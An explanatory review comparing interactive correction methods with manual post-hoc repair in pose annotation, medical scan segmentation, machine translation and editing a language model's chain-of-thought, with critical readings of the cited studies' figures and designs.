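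On PoseTrack21, a set of multi-person videos, one simulated correction per person raised IMPose's precision from 38.87 to 67.99. X-AnyLabeling, an automatic labelling tool, started at almost the same precision but rose only to 44.35 when the researchers replaced one joint per person in its output. With three corrections per person, IMPose reached 76.15, but only 47.88 with the tracker off. Most of the gain therefore came from the tracker reusing corrections in later frames.

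The savings varied greatly between datasets. Ge and colleagues measured clicks per appearance, counting a person visible in 100 frames as 100 appearances. To reach a precision of 95 on 3DPW, a set of outdoor videos, IMPose needed 0.037 clicks per appearance, or one click for every 27 appearances. Correcting the output of AlphaPose, an automatic pose estimator, took 3.15 clicks per appearance. On PoseTrack21, IMPose needed 4.55, compared with 5.03 for corrected X-AnyLabeling output and 5.61 for Click-Pose.

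Eight people also annotated six video clips with each of three methods. Correcting AlphaPose's output frame by frame took 14.10 seconds per person on PoseTrack21, compared with 10.64 for Click-Pose and 3.05 for IMPose. On 3DPW the times were 13.75, 10.96 and 4.13 seconds. People are unlikely to make four or five careful corrections in three seconds, so probably either the clips were easier than the dataset as a whole or the participants accepted poses well below a precision of 95. All eight had used the annotation platform before, so newcomers might be slower.

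The effect of a correction also fades over later frames. In five selected videos, a score for how closely a corrected joint stayed on target fell from 92.50 when users corrected every third frame to 89.03 when they corrected every twentieth. Using the tracker's estimate directly gave 81.41 at the longer interval. When joints had been out of sight for an average of about 65 frames, IMPose found them again only 4.13% of the time, so the user would nearly always have to correct them again.

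### A user who always finds the worst point

All these results except the two timing studies use simulated corrections, which always move the landmark with the largest error to exactly the right place. Kim and colleagues justify this by assuming that a doctor would fix an obvious mistake first, and they leave imprecise corrections by real users to future work. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of corrections to outlined images, notes that earlier systems did not estimate which errors people naturally choose to correct.

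Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice matters by trying three rules on ordinary photographs:

| Joint corrected | Precision after two clicks | After four clicks | After eight clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 90.3 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Lowest model confidence | 88.5 | 93.0 | 97.6 |
| Random | 84.2 | 90.1 | 96.5 |

A user who picked joints at random would need about four clicks to match what the ideal user achieves with two. Even so, four random clicks in Click-Pose did slightly better than four ideal ones on ViTPose's output, which reached 88.3. An interface could narrow the gap between random and ideal users by highlighting the joints with the lowest confidence, which doesn't require knowing the correct positions. A real person would probably fall between the two, since a misplaced knee is easy to see but the worst of 68 similar vertebra corners may not be.

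The simulation ends as soon as the average error reaches the target, but a doctor doesn't know the error and has to check the landmarks again after every recomputation to decide when to stop. In the 2022 system, a landmark that the doctor checked and rightly left alone can move, because the program passes on earlier positions only for the landmarks that the user has corrected. Manual revision never causes this problem, and the number of clicks doesn't include the time spent checking for it.

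A misplaced click could do even more harm. Suppose a doctor miscounts the vertebrae and drags a landmark to the matching corner of the bone below. With manual revision, only that point would be wrong. A network trained to trust every correction and preserve the usual distances between landmarks might move the other 12 down as well, and the result would look like a normal neck.

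## Clicking to correct an outlined region in a medical scan

Doctors often need the outline of a whole tumour or organ rather than a few landmarks, for example to plan radiotherapy. In interactive segmentation, the user clicks on an area that the model's outline has missed or wrongly included, and the model recomputes the whole outline. Alternatively, the user can edit the finished outline by hand with a brush and eraser.

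On a single image, brushing over a small error may take no longer than clicking on it. Brushing is more work on CT and MRI scans because they are stacks of slices. If the model cuts off the same edge of a tumour on 20 slices, the user has to repaint 20 outlines, whereas one click might correct them all. As with landmarks, though, recomputing can also change slices the user has already checked.

### Clicks as inputs and clicks as constraints

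RITM (Sofiiuk, Petrov and Konushin, 2022) gives the user's clicks to the network as extra input. The program marks each click as a small disc on a blank map the size of the image, with separate maps for missed areas and wrongly included ones. The network receives the image, both maps and its own previous outline, and computes a new outline in a single run. It learns to use clicks during training, where a simulated user clicks on its errors. The new outline doesn't have to agree with the clicks, so a clicked spot can stay wrong.

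BRS, an older method whose initials stand for "backpropagating refinement scheme", treats clicks as constraints. If the outline contradicts a click, BRS keeps the network's settings fixed and searches for a small change Δ to the click maps, x, that brings the output into line. It minimises

Σᵢ (f(x + Δ)ᵢ − lᵢ)² + λ‖Δ‖²

Here f(x + Δ)ᵢ is the network's output at clicked pixel i, between 0 and 1, and lᵢ is the value the user wants there, 1 for a missed area and 0 for a wrongly included one. The first term penalises disagreement with the clicks, and the second penalises large changes. The sum covers every click so far, so a new correction that undoes an old one is penalised.

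*f-BRS* (2020) describes a faster version that changes features inside the network instead of its inputs. As an example with invented numbers, suppose it can adjust only one internal value, by an amount Δ, and λ is 0.1. The outline includes every pixel whose output is above 0.5, and the user clicks on a missed piece of tumour where the output is 0.3.

| Pixel | Output before | Effect of Δ | Output after |
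|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked pixel, tumour | 0.30 | +0.50Δ | 0.80 |
| Pixel nearby, also tumour | 0.40 | +0.40Δ | 0.80 |
| Healthy tissue | 0.10 | +0.05Δ | 0.15 |

The best value of Δ is 1. The correction spreads to the second pixel because the network's output there depends on the same internal value. The healthy tissue stays outside the outline.

BRS runs the whole network forwards and backwards for every small adjustment. f-BRS runs the early layers once, stores the result and repeats only the later layers. If the later layers account for a tenth of the computation, 20 adjustments take about as much computation as three full runs instead of 20.

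The shortcut doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. *Generalizing Interactive Backpropagating Refinement for Dense Prediction* (2021) compares several versions by their overlap score (1 is perfect), averaged over a series of clicks. Adjusting the click maps scored 0.832, adjusting the image 0.853, and the best way of adjusting internal features 0.859. These methods are now mainly of historical interest, and current systems for medical scans are several times faster to use.

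### One scribble for a whole tumour

*nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) feeds corrections into the network as extra inputs, as RITM does, but works on whole 3D scans. The user can click, scribble, draw a box or loosely circle an area with a "lasso" on any one slice, and the network returns an outline for the whole volume. The network also takes its own latest outline as input. Each new correction multiplies the strength of all earlier ones by 0.9, so after five more corrections a click enters the network at 59% of its original strength.

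The network was trained on 64,518 scans with simulated users. Some switch tools at random, some keep one tool for several corrections, and some never change. The correct outline also varies during training, because a doctor outlining a liver may want to include its tumour, leave it out or outline the tumour alone. Improving a model's accuracy can't determine which of these the user wants, so only a person can supply this kind of correction.

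Clicks were the least informative kind of correction. Overlap was measured by the *Dice score*, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The average score over a series of simulated corrections was 83.42 out of 100 for lassos and 71.76 for clicks. In a separate test on heart scans, experts' scribbles on only three slices gave a score of 84.3, while ScribblePrompt, a competing method that works slice by slice, scored 81.0 with scribbles on every slice.

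The study with doctors covered 12 tumours in CT and MRI scans from radiotherapy planning. Outlining a tumour took an average of 179 seconds with nnInteractive, 72% less than the 635 seconds it took by hand. The times varied widely, with standard deviations of 114 seconds with nnInteractive and 343 seconds by hand. Waiting for the computer accounts for little of the time with nnInteractive, since the network takes 0.12 to 0.2 seconds to recompute the outline of a small structure and about 1.2 seconds for a liver.

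The outlines made with nnInteractive had a median Dice score of 0.794 against a specialist's hand-drawn outlines and 0.853 against those of a resident, a doctor in specialist training. The specialist's and resident's outlines scored 0.842 against each other. Isensee and colleagues found no significant differences and conclude that the tool performs at expert level, but 12 tumours are too few to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. A bigger limitation for judging intervention is that the doctors in the manual comparison drew every outline from scratch. They might have saved much of the same time by repairing nnInteractive's first outline with a brush.

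### Nine residents and eight sets of scans

Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026), in *IMVS*, tested more methods with more people. Their system carries a correction from slice to slice:

1. The user scribbles on one slice, and a small network redraws the outline there.
2. The program immediately trains that small network further on the corrected outline.
3. A second network, whose settings stay fixed, carries the outline forward through as many as 17 slices.
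4. The user steps in when an outline looks wrong, and the process starts again from that slice.

The system therefore combines intervention with retraining, since a correction changes both the current scan and the settings used on later ones. With retraining, a scan needed four corrections on average instead of 18, and the outline stayed usable for 12 slices at a time instead of three.

Nine residents used every method on eight sets of CT and MRI scans and moved on when they found an outline satisfactory. The table gives times in minutes, with the number of corrections in brackets where the study counted them. The last column gives the totals for all eight sets. "Copying" means drawing one slice by hand, copying that outline to the next slice and editing it. MedSAM2 is a medical version of SAM2, a general model for outlining objects in pictures and video.

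| Method | Liver tumours | Liver blood vessels | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 73.5 | 96.3 | 373.5 |
| By hand, with copying | 47.6 | 61.9 | 240.9 |
| f-BRS | 17.6 (27) | 22.8 (126) | 76.3 (275) |
| MedSAM2 | 4.2 (5) | 11.3 (19) | 25.9 (42) |
| nnInteractive | 3.7 (4) | 11.0 (23) | 24.5 (50) |
| IMVS | 3.2 (4) | 10.7 (20) | 23.1 (42) |

Reen and colleagues report that IMVS is 14.4 times faster than copying and 1.9 times faster than 3D interactive methods, but the total times give a ratio of 10.4 for copying. The 1.9 figure matches the comparison with PRISM, an earlier 3D method that took 43.7 minutes in all, whereas nnInteractive took only 6% longer than IMVS. Switching from drawing by hand to any current system therefore makes a much larger difference to the time taken than the choice among current systems.

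The manual times look oddly uniform. Copying the outline from the previous slice took 63% to 65% as long as plain drawing on all eight sets, including the liver vessels. Vessels branch and twist, so copying should help much less there than on a smooth organ. The exact size of clicking's advantage over manual work is doubtful until someone repeats the measurement, although an error large enough to remove it seems unlikely.

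The stopping rule affects the results too. The outlines that residents accepted had a Dice score of about 0.885, which the researchers used as an automatic threshold. On seven of the sets, they also counted the corrections needed to reach 0.90. IMVS needed 7.1 on average, compared with 3.1 to satisfy the residents on the same sets, and MedSAM2 needed 10.1, compared with 3.3. A small increase in the required accuracy can double or triple the number of corrections. The extra accuracy may not be worth that effort, since the residents' outlines agreed with one another at only about 0.89.

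Carrying outlines forward also spreads mistakes. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that an early drift affects every later slice. Their program, *UniPro*, is another slice-by-slice system, and it always keeps the starting slice among the five it refers to when outlining the next one. In training, it carries the outline back to the starting slice and penalises any mismatch with the true outline there.

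IMVS relies on the user to notice drift. When a resident accepts a slice, the program stores its outline and uses it to guide the next ones, so an error the resident overlooks can spread. The number of corrections doesn't reveal how often this happens. In *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, the review from October 2026, the problem appears as an equation. If users mark only real errors, then

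share of places marked = share that are wrong × share of errors that users notice and mark

If residents correct 15% of the slices in a scan, they may have found every error, or 30% of the slices may have been wrong and they missed half of those. To find out, someone would have to check a random sample of the uncorrected slices.

### When a correct first click makes the outline worse

An accurate click can make an outline worse overall. Qin, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated clicks in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement*. They built an ultrasound model, SonoBase, and compared it with SAM2 and MedSAM2 on seven image sets not used to train SonoBase. Each model first received a box around the structure. The simulation then compared the model's outline with the correct one and clicked on an area that was missing or wrongly included,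 so every click was accurate.

The scores are *intersection over union*, the area the two outlines share as a percentage of the total area they cover together. This measure is stricter than the Dice score. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 80% but an intersection over union of 67%.

| Model | Box only | 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks | 7 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
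| SAM2 | 73.14 | 66.60 | 75.32 | 77.24 | 77.34 |
| MedSAM2 | 71.52 | 68.59 | 77.28 | 80.79 | 82.47 |
| SonoBase | 79.78 | 82.11 | 85.75 | 87.12 | 87.54 |

On average, a single correct click made SAM2's outline worse. By the third click, both older models had recovered, but SAM2 was only about two points above its starting score.

Using a brush to paint in missing pixels that belong to the structure always raises the score, because it increases the shared area and leaves the combined area unchanged. After a click, the model may redraw the whole boundary, which can lower the score.

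Qin and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of a box and a click, which they think models without ultrasound training handle badly. Some of their data supports this. When the same two models started from a single point instead of a box, the first corrective click raised MedSAM2's score from 34.43 to 49.09 and SAM2's from 27.68 to 38.95. But on eight other sets of ultrasound images, a click after a box raised both models' scores by one or two points, so the combination doesn't always do harm. The averages also don't show how many individual outlines got worse.

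An interface could show the old and new outlines together and let users reject the new one, but this would add a decision to every click.

### What counts as human time

The ultrasound study also estimates annotation time, assuming four seconds for a box and two for each click. By this estimate, SonoBase needs six seconds to reach a score of 80 on the unfamiliar images, and MedSAM2 needs 14. Measurements discussed in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* suggest that the assumed times are too low.

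In a study by Benenson, Popov and Ferrari, 100 full-time annotators corrected outlines in three rounds, with up to four clicks per round. They took about four seconds to decide that an outline needed no clicks, as long as Qin and colleagues allow for drawing a box. The average time per round rose from 10.8 seconds in the first round to 11.9 in the third, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. The main measure in the landmark experiments, the number of clicks, doesn't include the time spent looking for errors.

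The review therefore distinguishes the number of marks from the time and effort a person spends. That effort can include inspecting the image, moving between slices, undoing mistakes and waiting, and even a round without any marks takes time. The standard simulation also underestimates the number of clicks needed. In the RClicks experiments, simulations based on real users' behaviour needed roughly 5% to 29% more clicks to reach the same accuracy.

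Studies that measure time differ in what they include:

- In RootPainter3D, a physician outlined 933 hearts while a model learned from the corrections. The last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand. The times include checking but leave out any pause of 20 seconds or more, and the early hearts took longer with the model's help than by hand.
- In a study of MedSAM, two radiologists outlined ten adrenal tumours. The assisted times cover placing the first marks, running the model and repairing its outline by hand. Both radiologists worked by hand first and with the model a week later, so familiarity with the cases may have helped.
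- Benenson and colleagues measured 34 seconds per corrected outline, but compared this with an estimate of 108 seconds for older outlines that other people had drawn.

All three compare model-assisted outlining with drawing from scratch, so they share the limitation of the nnInteractive study. Repairing a finished outline by hand can save just as much time. In XpertLoop, another project in the review, radiologists corrected a well-trained model's finished outlines, which took up to 90.3% less time than drawing by hand for kidneys and 48.2% less for tumours. The 72% saving with nnInteractive falls between these figures, although the scans and the people were different.

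Going by the review's descriptions, none of the ten studies in its main table times both kinds of repair on the same model's outline. BIFSeg comes closest. Two clinical users scribbled corrections on the same initial outlines of brain tumours, and the researchers fed identical scribbles to two methods of recomputing the outlines. Retraining the network on the image being corrected gave a Dice score of 87.49% for the tumour core, while an older statistical method gave 85.93%. The same scribbles can thus produce different results depending on how the computer uses them, but no one in that comparison repaired the outlines with a brush.

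## Correcting a translation word by word or after it is finished

Researchers have compared the two kinds of correction for longer in translation than in any other field. Translators call correcting a program's finished draft *post-editing*. In *interactive translation*, the translator corrects one word, and the program keeps everything up to and including that word and rewrites the rest. Several trials have timed translators working both ways, but the research on outlining scans lacks such a comparison.

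### Finding the best ending

Let x be the source sentence, p the prefix and s an ending, or suffix. Domingo and Casacuberta (2019), in *An Interactive Machine Translation Framework for Modernizing Historical Documents*, give the standard formula, which they credit to Barrachina and colleagues:

best ending = the s that maximises P(s | x, p)

By the definition of conditional probability,

P(s | x, p) = P(p s | x) / P(p | x)

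The denominator is the same for every ending, so the program needs the most probable whole sentence that begins with the prefix.

Suppose a translator is putting "The new car is expensive" into French for a client whose glossary requires the word "véhicule". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Translation | Probability at first | After the translator types "Le" |
|---|---|---|
| La nouvelle voiture est chère | 50% | 0% |
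| La nouvelle voiture coûte cher | 25% | 0% |
| Le nouveau véhicule est cher | 12% | 60% |
| Le nouveau véhicule coûte cher | 5% | 25% |
| Other sentences beginning with "Le" | 3% | 15% |
| All other sentences | 5% | 0% |

The program first proposes the sentence in the top row. "Véhicule" is masculine, so a post-editor has to change four of the five words. In interactive translation, the translator changes "La" to "Le", and the program makes the other three changes when it generates a new ending.

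No program can list every possible sentence. Neural models instead write one word at a time, so the probability of a sentence is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To use a correction, the program replaces its own words with the translator's and continues the translation from there, a method called *prefix-constrained decoding*. A language model can continue from an edited reasoning step in the same way. *Predictive Translation Memory in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2020) gives an example from Lilt, a commercial translation platform. For "Fan Replacement Instructions", Lilt proposes the Italian "Istruzioni di sostituzione della ventola". If the translator types "per" instead of "di", the next word becomes "la", because the new preposition needs an article.

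### Four technical problems

When translators type the start of a translation, they can include names, new terms and spelling mistakes that the program would never have produced. Older systems built their translations from stored phrase pairs, so they couldn't continue from a word that wasn't in the store. Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, solved this by adding temporary rules before each search. These rules allowed any source word to translate into the unknown word, but they scored lower than any existing rule, so the program used them only as a last resort.

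A neural model can continue from any prefix, though not always sensibly. Domingo and Casacuberta trained models to put old Spanish into modern Spanish. In one example from *Don Quixote*, a simulated user corrected the first word to "Durmamos" ("let us sleep"), and the neural model followed it with "duradas", a word that doesn't exist. On a 14th-century text, for which they had no suitable training data, the simulated user had to type 96 words for every 100 in the finished version. Correcting the original medieval text directly took only 86, so new endings from a model this weak make more work than they save.

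**Corrections that stop inside a word.** Neural models write in units that may be whole words or parts of words, and a translator who has typed two letters hasn't completed a unit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synslator*, describe a translation tool that handles this by restricting the vocabulary:

next unit = the most probable v, given x and the prefix, among units that begin with the typed letters

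In one example, the translator deletes everything after "flush" and types "fo". The program can then choose only among units starting with "fo", such as "for" and "follow", no matter how probable "to" is. It picks "for" and writes the rest of the sentence. Typing a space marks the word as finished.

The program has to generate a new ending for the sentence whenever the translator types something it didn't predict. Early users of Green and colleagues' system found it sluggish when it took more than about 300 milliseconds to respond. To stay within that limit, the researchers left out features that would have improved the translations. By 2020, Lilt computed 90% of its suggestions in under 500 milliseconds, but for 8% of the text that translators entered, the suggestion was missing or out of date.

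**Edits in the middle of a sentence.** A new ending can overwrite later words that were already right. Lilt offered suggestions only at the end of the typed text, and Kovacs found that translators entered 20% of their text somewhere else. To keep the words on both sides, a program has to fill the gap between an accepted beginning p and an accepted ending s. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Guided Decoding in Providing Suggestions for Interactive Machine Translation*, look for

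the r that maximises P(p r s | x)

where r is the text in the gap. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, since the gap has no end-of-sentence mark. Their program writes the gap one unit at a time. After each unit it attaches the accepted ending and calculates how probable the whole sentence is, with an adjustment for length. Once this score has stopped rising for a few steps, the program goes back to the best version.

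In one test sentence, the subject before "is to be appointed for two and a half years" is wrong, and the correct replacement is "he". If the program continued to "he will", the sentence would read "he will is to be appointed", which is very improbable, so the score would fall. The program generates only the words for the gap and a few extra units, while the older method used for comparison regenerates the whole sentence. This cut computing time by an average of 63.4%, and the suggestions were closer to the reference answers.

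### Savings in keystrokes

*IMTLAB* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared how much typing each approach requires. It counted one keystroke for each character inserted and one for each deletion, and ignored mouse movements. A simulated user edited each translation until it matched a reference. In the interactive version, this user always corrected the leftmost wrong word.

| Languages | Post-editing | Interactive | Keystrokes saved |
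|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 86.4 | 62.8 | 27% |
| German to English | 73.4 | 57.7 | 21% |
| Chinese to English | 104.8 | 80.4 | 23% |
| English to Chinese | 36.7 | 29.6 | 19% |

Being able to correct words in any order didn't reduce the typing further. The best gap-filling model needed almost as few keystrokes as left-to-right correction, but never fewer. With an older method of forcing chosen words into a translation, correcting in random order took 104.5 keystrokes for English to German, more than post-editing.

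Three human translators then worked on 100 sentences in each direction. They needed about 41 keystrokes per sentence with the gap-filling model, compared with 72 when post-editing the same model's output. They also typed much less than the simulated users, because they learned which edits would produce a good new ending. In image outlining, by contrast, realistic clicking required more corrections than the standard simulation did.

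The translators had to reproduce a fixed reference translation, so they didn't have to decide how to translate the text. Keystroke counts, like click counts, also don't include reading, and the interactive systems produced an average of three or four rounds of text per sentence.

### Slower in the early trials

A system that reduces keystrokes can still slow translators down. *Human-centered, augmented machine translation* (Briva-Iglesias, 2025) reports that simulations of TransType, the first interactive system, predicted up to 66% fewer keystrokes. Translators who used it were up to 35% less productive than when they typed without help, although they believed they had worked faster. Its successor, TransType2, raised productivity by 12.5% to 20% over unaided translation in a 2006 trial, but the trial did not compare it with post-editing.

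Koehn made the first direct comparison in 2009, with ten students. Post-editing was 39% faster, although the students liked the interactive version better.

Green and colleagues repeated the comparison with professionals. They built an interface called Predictive Translation Memory, which displays a full suggested translation in grey and updates it as the translator types. A menu at the cursor lists alternatives for the next few words. For post-editing, they switched these aids off and put the program's translation in the text box.

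They recruited 16 freelance translators for French to English and 16 for English to German, and excluded three from the analysis. Each worked on about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, slightly more than a normal day's work, with some sentences in each mode. Other professionals then compared the translations in pairs, without regard to the time taken. The last two columns give the estimated chance that a translation made in each mode would win such a comparison.

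| Languages | Post-editing, seconds per sentence | Interactive, seconds per sentence | Post-editing, chance of winning | Interactive, chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 46.0 | 54.6 | 47.2% | 52.7% |
| English to German | 51.8 | 63.3 | 47.4% | 46.7% |

Interactive translation was slower than editing the finished translation, by 18.7% for French to English and 22.1% for English to German. Both differences were statistically significant. Over the 150 French sentences, it would add about 21 minutes. The quality gain was significant only for French to English, where the program's translations were better to begin with. A translator paid by the word would probably not accept spending a fifth more time for such a small improvement.

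Inexperience may explain some of the delay. All the translators knew post-editing, but the interactive mode was new to them, and their only preparation was a short video and a practice area. They usually got faster as the experiment went on, and many thought they could have matched their post-editing speed with more practice.

The trial also tested whether interactive corrections or post-edited text were more useful for retraining the program. For English to German, retraining on interactive corrections reduced the editing that new translations needed from 44.05 to 42.35 edits per 100 words. Retraining on post-edited text reduced it from 41.05 to 40.34. Nearly all of the larger reduction, which Green and colleagues count in favour of interactive work, came from extra information that only the interactive interface had recorded. Without that information, the reduction was only 0.06, smaller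 than with post-editing.

Trials of another research system, CasMaCat, gave mixed results. *Interactive translation prediction versus conventional post-editing* reports that, even with little training, nine professionals could be as productive working interactively as post-editing, and used fewer keystrokes. But according to Briva-Iglesias, post-editing was faster in later CasMaCat trials. In one of them, five translators improved over time. The researchers projected that interactive work would overtake post-editing after nine or ten weeks, although the trial did not run long enough to test this.

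### The Synslator trial

Synslator's developers report a clear gain in speed. They recruited ten translators, each with eight years' experience translating information technology texts between Chinese and English, and randomly split them into two groups. For three weeks, both groups translated the same projects with the same translation model, which also drew on their earlier work. One group post-edited fixed text, and the other used Synslator's interactive features.

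| Week | Words translated by each group | Post-editing, words per hour | Synslator, words per hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,344 | 611 | 661 | +8% |
| 2 | 78,882 | 531 | 631 | +19% |
| 3 | 44,750 | 559 | 627 | +12% |
| Total | 213,976 | 568 | 643 | +13% |

The work took 376 hours with post-editing and 333 hours with Synslator. These were real projects, far larger than most trials, and they compared Synslator with post-editing rather than unaided translation.

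The large number of words doesn't make up for having only five translators in each group. Nobody worked in both modes, so a difference between the translators could look like a difference between the tools. If everyone worked equal hours, two people in the Synslator group who were naturally a third faster than the other eight would produce a 13% gain. Wang and colleagues give no results for individual translators and no significance test. They also don't compare the quality of the finished translations, which matters because people can work faster by checking less.

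Even if the whole gain came from the tool, the trial couldn't show which part of the tool produced it. Synslator completes the sentence after each correction, and a box under each sentence lists three alternatives for the next few words. Once the translator has accepted more than ten words, the box adds a suggestion from a language model, based only on whether the English is fluent. Only the interactive group had these features, and it had all of them.

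A separate test without translators suggests that the box could help. Given the beginning of a reference translation, the model predicted the next word correctly 52.3% of the time. When the suggestions in the box were also counted, at least one was correct 62.6% of the time. But a translator has to look down and read the box to benefit, and the test didn't measure that effort. A third group with sentence completion but no box would have separated the effect of the box from that of sentence completion.

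### What translators do with the suggestions

Users of an interactive tool don't always use its interactive features. Kovacs analysed how translators entered text in Lilt in August and September 2020. The program's suggestion matched what they wanted for 46% of the text. They accepted most of these suggestions with a key but typed the others by hand. For another 27%, an up-to-date suggestion was available but wrong.

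Translators used no suggestions in 41% of sentences, and in 40% they accepted individual words. In another 10% they accepted a complete suggestion and then edited it, which is post-editing. Most users (80%) never post-edited, while 17% did so for more than half their sentences. A trial that gives everyone the interactive tool therefore measures a mixture of word-by-word correction and post-editing, unless it prevents people from accepting complete suggestions.

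Translators working in Lilt spent 57% of their time writing and editing the translation. A tool that made this part a quarter faster would shorten the whole job by only about 11%.

### Better drafts and large language models

Briva-Iglesias compared the two modes in Lilt with 11 professionals who translated English legal contracts into Spanish over two weeks. Everyone worked in both modes with the same translation model, which removes the main weakness of the Synslator trial. Translators produced significantly more words per hour in the interactive mode, and their translations were more fluent and conveyed the meaning equally well. They rated the experience of the interactive mode 1.24 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.72 for post-editing.

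The translators had ten 45-minute interactive sessions but only three of post-editing, on the first, sixth and last days, so by the last comparison they had much more recent practice with the interactive mode. Briva-Iglesias chose this imbalance because all of them had post-edited before, for an average of ten months, but none had used interactive translation. The result probably applies to translators who have had time to learn the tool, unlike the result of the 2014 trial, which applies to those on their first day with it.

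The program's drafts were already good before any editing, with reviewers giving them an average of 3.4 out of 4 for meaning and 3.65 for fluency. Interactive translation still had an advantage in 2025, even though drafts had improved. Across the trials, interactive work went from much slower than post-editing to somewhat faster as translation models improved, though the languages, tools and amount of practice also changed. One likely reason is that a model that writes better first drafts also writes better endings after a correction.

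In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their specialised gap-filling model with a version of ChatGPT that is now long out of date. ChatGPT's drafts were better, needing 66.9 keystrokes to post-edit compared with 72. When translators worked interactively, the difference was smaller, with 39.3 keystrokes for ChatGPT and 40.7 for the specialised model. ChatGPT often changed words that the translator had already accepted, despite instructions to keep them. It also took about three seconds to respond, compared with 0.17 seconds for the specialised model.

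Both faults depend partly on how the researchers gave the model the accepted words. They used a written instruction, which a language model may fail to follow. A program with direct access to the model can insert those words at the start of the translation, so they can't change.

Recomputation could be less useful when drafts are very accurate because, as with the contact forms, it can't help when there is only one error. If errors occur at random and average two per sentence, about 59% of sentences have at least two. If the average falls to 0.3, fewer than 4% do. Translators would still need to change terminology or style, since a good draft can use "voiture" where the client wants "véhicule".

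Research with current language models has moved towards other ways of helping translators. *CHORUS* (2026) presents a design in which several AI agents work with a professional translator, and argues that such systems should respond to the effort behind a translator's feedback as well as to the feedback itself. No trial yet seems to have timed professionals correcting a 2026 language model's translations both word by word and after they are finished, so it is unclear whether the advantage measured in 2025 still holds.

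## Editing a language model's written reasoning

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and each new word depends on the words already written. A mistake in the second step of a physics solution therefore tends to cause errors in later steps. A user can point out the mistake in a follow-up message, but *Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often apologise and then repeat it. The paper's method instead lets the user edit the wrong step and has the model redo the steps that follow.

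*Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023) proposed a way for people to correct a language model's written reasoning. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the system generates several answers, shows the user those with high confidence and refines them through feedback. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) lets users change the reasoning steps directly. It draws the reasoning as a graph with one node per step. A user can delete a step and everything that depends on it, or write a new step for the model to continue from.

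On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised accuracy from 74.8% to 91.7%, but the evidence is weak. The study had 24 participants, who could probably have solved the problems themselves, and it used Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. Participants without the editing tools could only accept an answer or request a completely new one, so the study doesn't compare editing with sending a follow-up message. The paper also credits some well-known work to the wrong authors, which reduces confidence in the rest.

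In the paper's worked example, the model correctly counts 98 animal legs on a farm, then adds two for the farmer. The user deletes the last two steps and accepts 98 as the answer. This is post-hoc correction rather than an intervention, because the model recomputes nothing after the edit.

### Turning an edit into a new prompt

In Deep Interaction, the user edits the reasoning much like a document with tracked changes. The program then does the following:

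1. It compares the old and new text and splits the result into the part before the edit, the edit itself and the part after it.
2. In the part before, it cuts stock phrases such as "to solve this" and masks the numbers, so that the model is less likely to repeat a memorised solution.
3. It puts asterisks around the edit to draw the model's attention to it.
4. It removes the part after the edit, except for any headings, because those steps may build on the mistake.
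5. A second language model, the "reprompter", rewrites what is left as a short set of hints.
6. The program adds the hints to the original question and sends both as a new prompt.

The model therefore starts again with an edited trace as input, rather than resuming its earlier reasoning at the corrected step. Its new reasoning doesn't have to agree with the hints.

One of the paper's examples is a physics problem about two objects joined by a string: A, which weighs 10 newtons, and B, which weighs 6. The model assumed that neither was accelerating, found that the string would have to pull with both 10 and 6 newtons, and settled on the average, 8. The user replaced the faulty steps with a note that A pulls B along, that both have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 newtons divides between them according to mass. B has 6/16 of the mass, so the net force on it is 4 × 6/16 = 1.5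 newtons, and the string pulls with 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 newtons. After the edit, the model solved the problem on its first attempt.

The user had supplied the net force and the rule for dividing it, which left the model little more than arithmetic, though Zhou and colleagues describe this as a simple revision without computational hints. The same note in a follow-up message might have worked just as well. The program shortens the text before the edit but doesn't check whether it is true, so the rewritten prompt kept a fragment of the model's original mistake, a remark about objects at rest or moving at constant velocity.

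The reprompter can also distort the correction. In a check of 617 rewritten edits, another language model judged that 87.2% preserved what the user meant. The solving model made the correction in 89.0% of the cases judged faithful and 69.6% of the others.

*SafeWork-R1* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025), a report on a reasoning model of the same name, describes an earlier version of the editing mode. Invited users are now trying out the mode on the model's online platform. They can edit only the most recent reasoning, since a change further back could contradict the conversation that followed.

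### Compared with describing the mistake

The main comparison uses STEM20K, a collection of 20,000 difficult questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The table gives the percentage of questions solved within each number of correction rounds.

| Kind of correction | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | 65.18% | 72.93% | 78.72% | 80.35% |
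| Edited reasoning | 74.89% | 79.27% | 81.52% | 86.69% |
| Edited reasoning, expert mode | 82.36% | 86.45% | 89.55% | 92.41% |

One round of editing did better than two rounds of messages. In expert mode, the user may also do part of the calculation, so the last row measures human problem-solving as well as the editing method.

It is unclear how many failures each method repaired. According to Zhou and colleagues, the model solved 54.15% of the questions without help, which would mean that one round of messages repaired 24% of its failures and one round of edits 45%. But the earlier *SafeWork-R1* gives the same four percentages for messages and states that they cover only the 10,830 questions the model first got wrong. That number is exactly 54.15% of 20,000, so the same share counts as right answers in one paper and wrong answers in the other. If *SafeWork-R1* is correct, messages repaired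 65% of the failures and edits 75%. Edits repaired more failures under both descriptions, by 21 percentage points under the first and 10 under the second.

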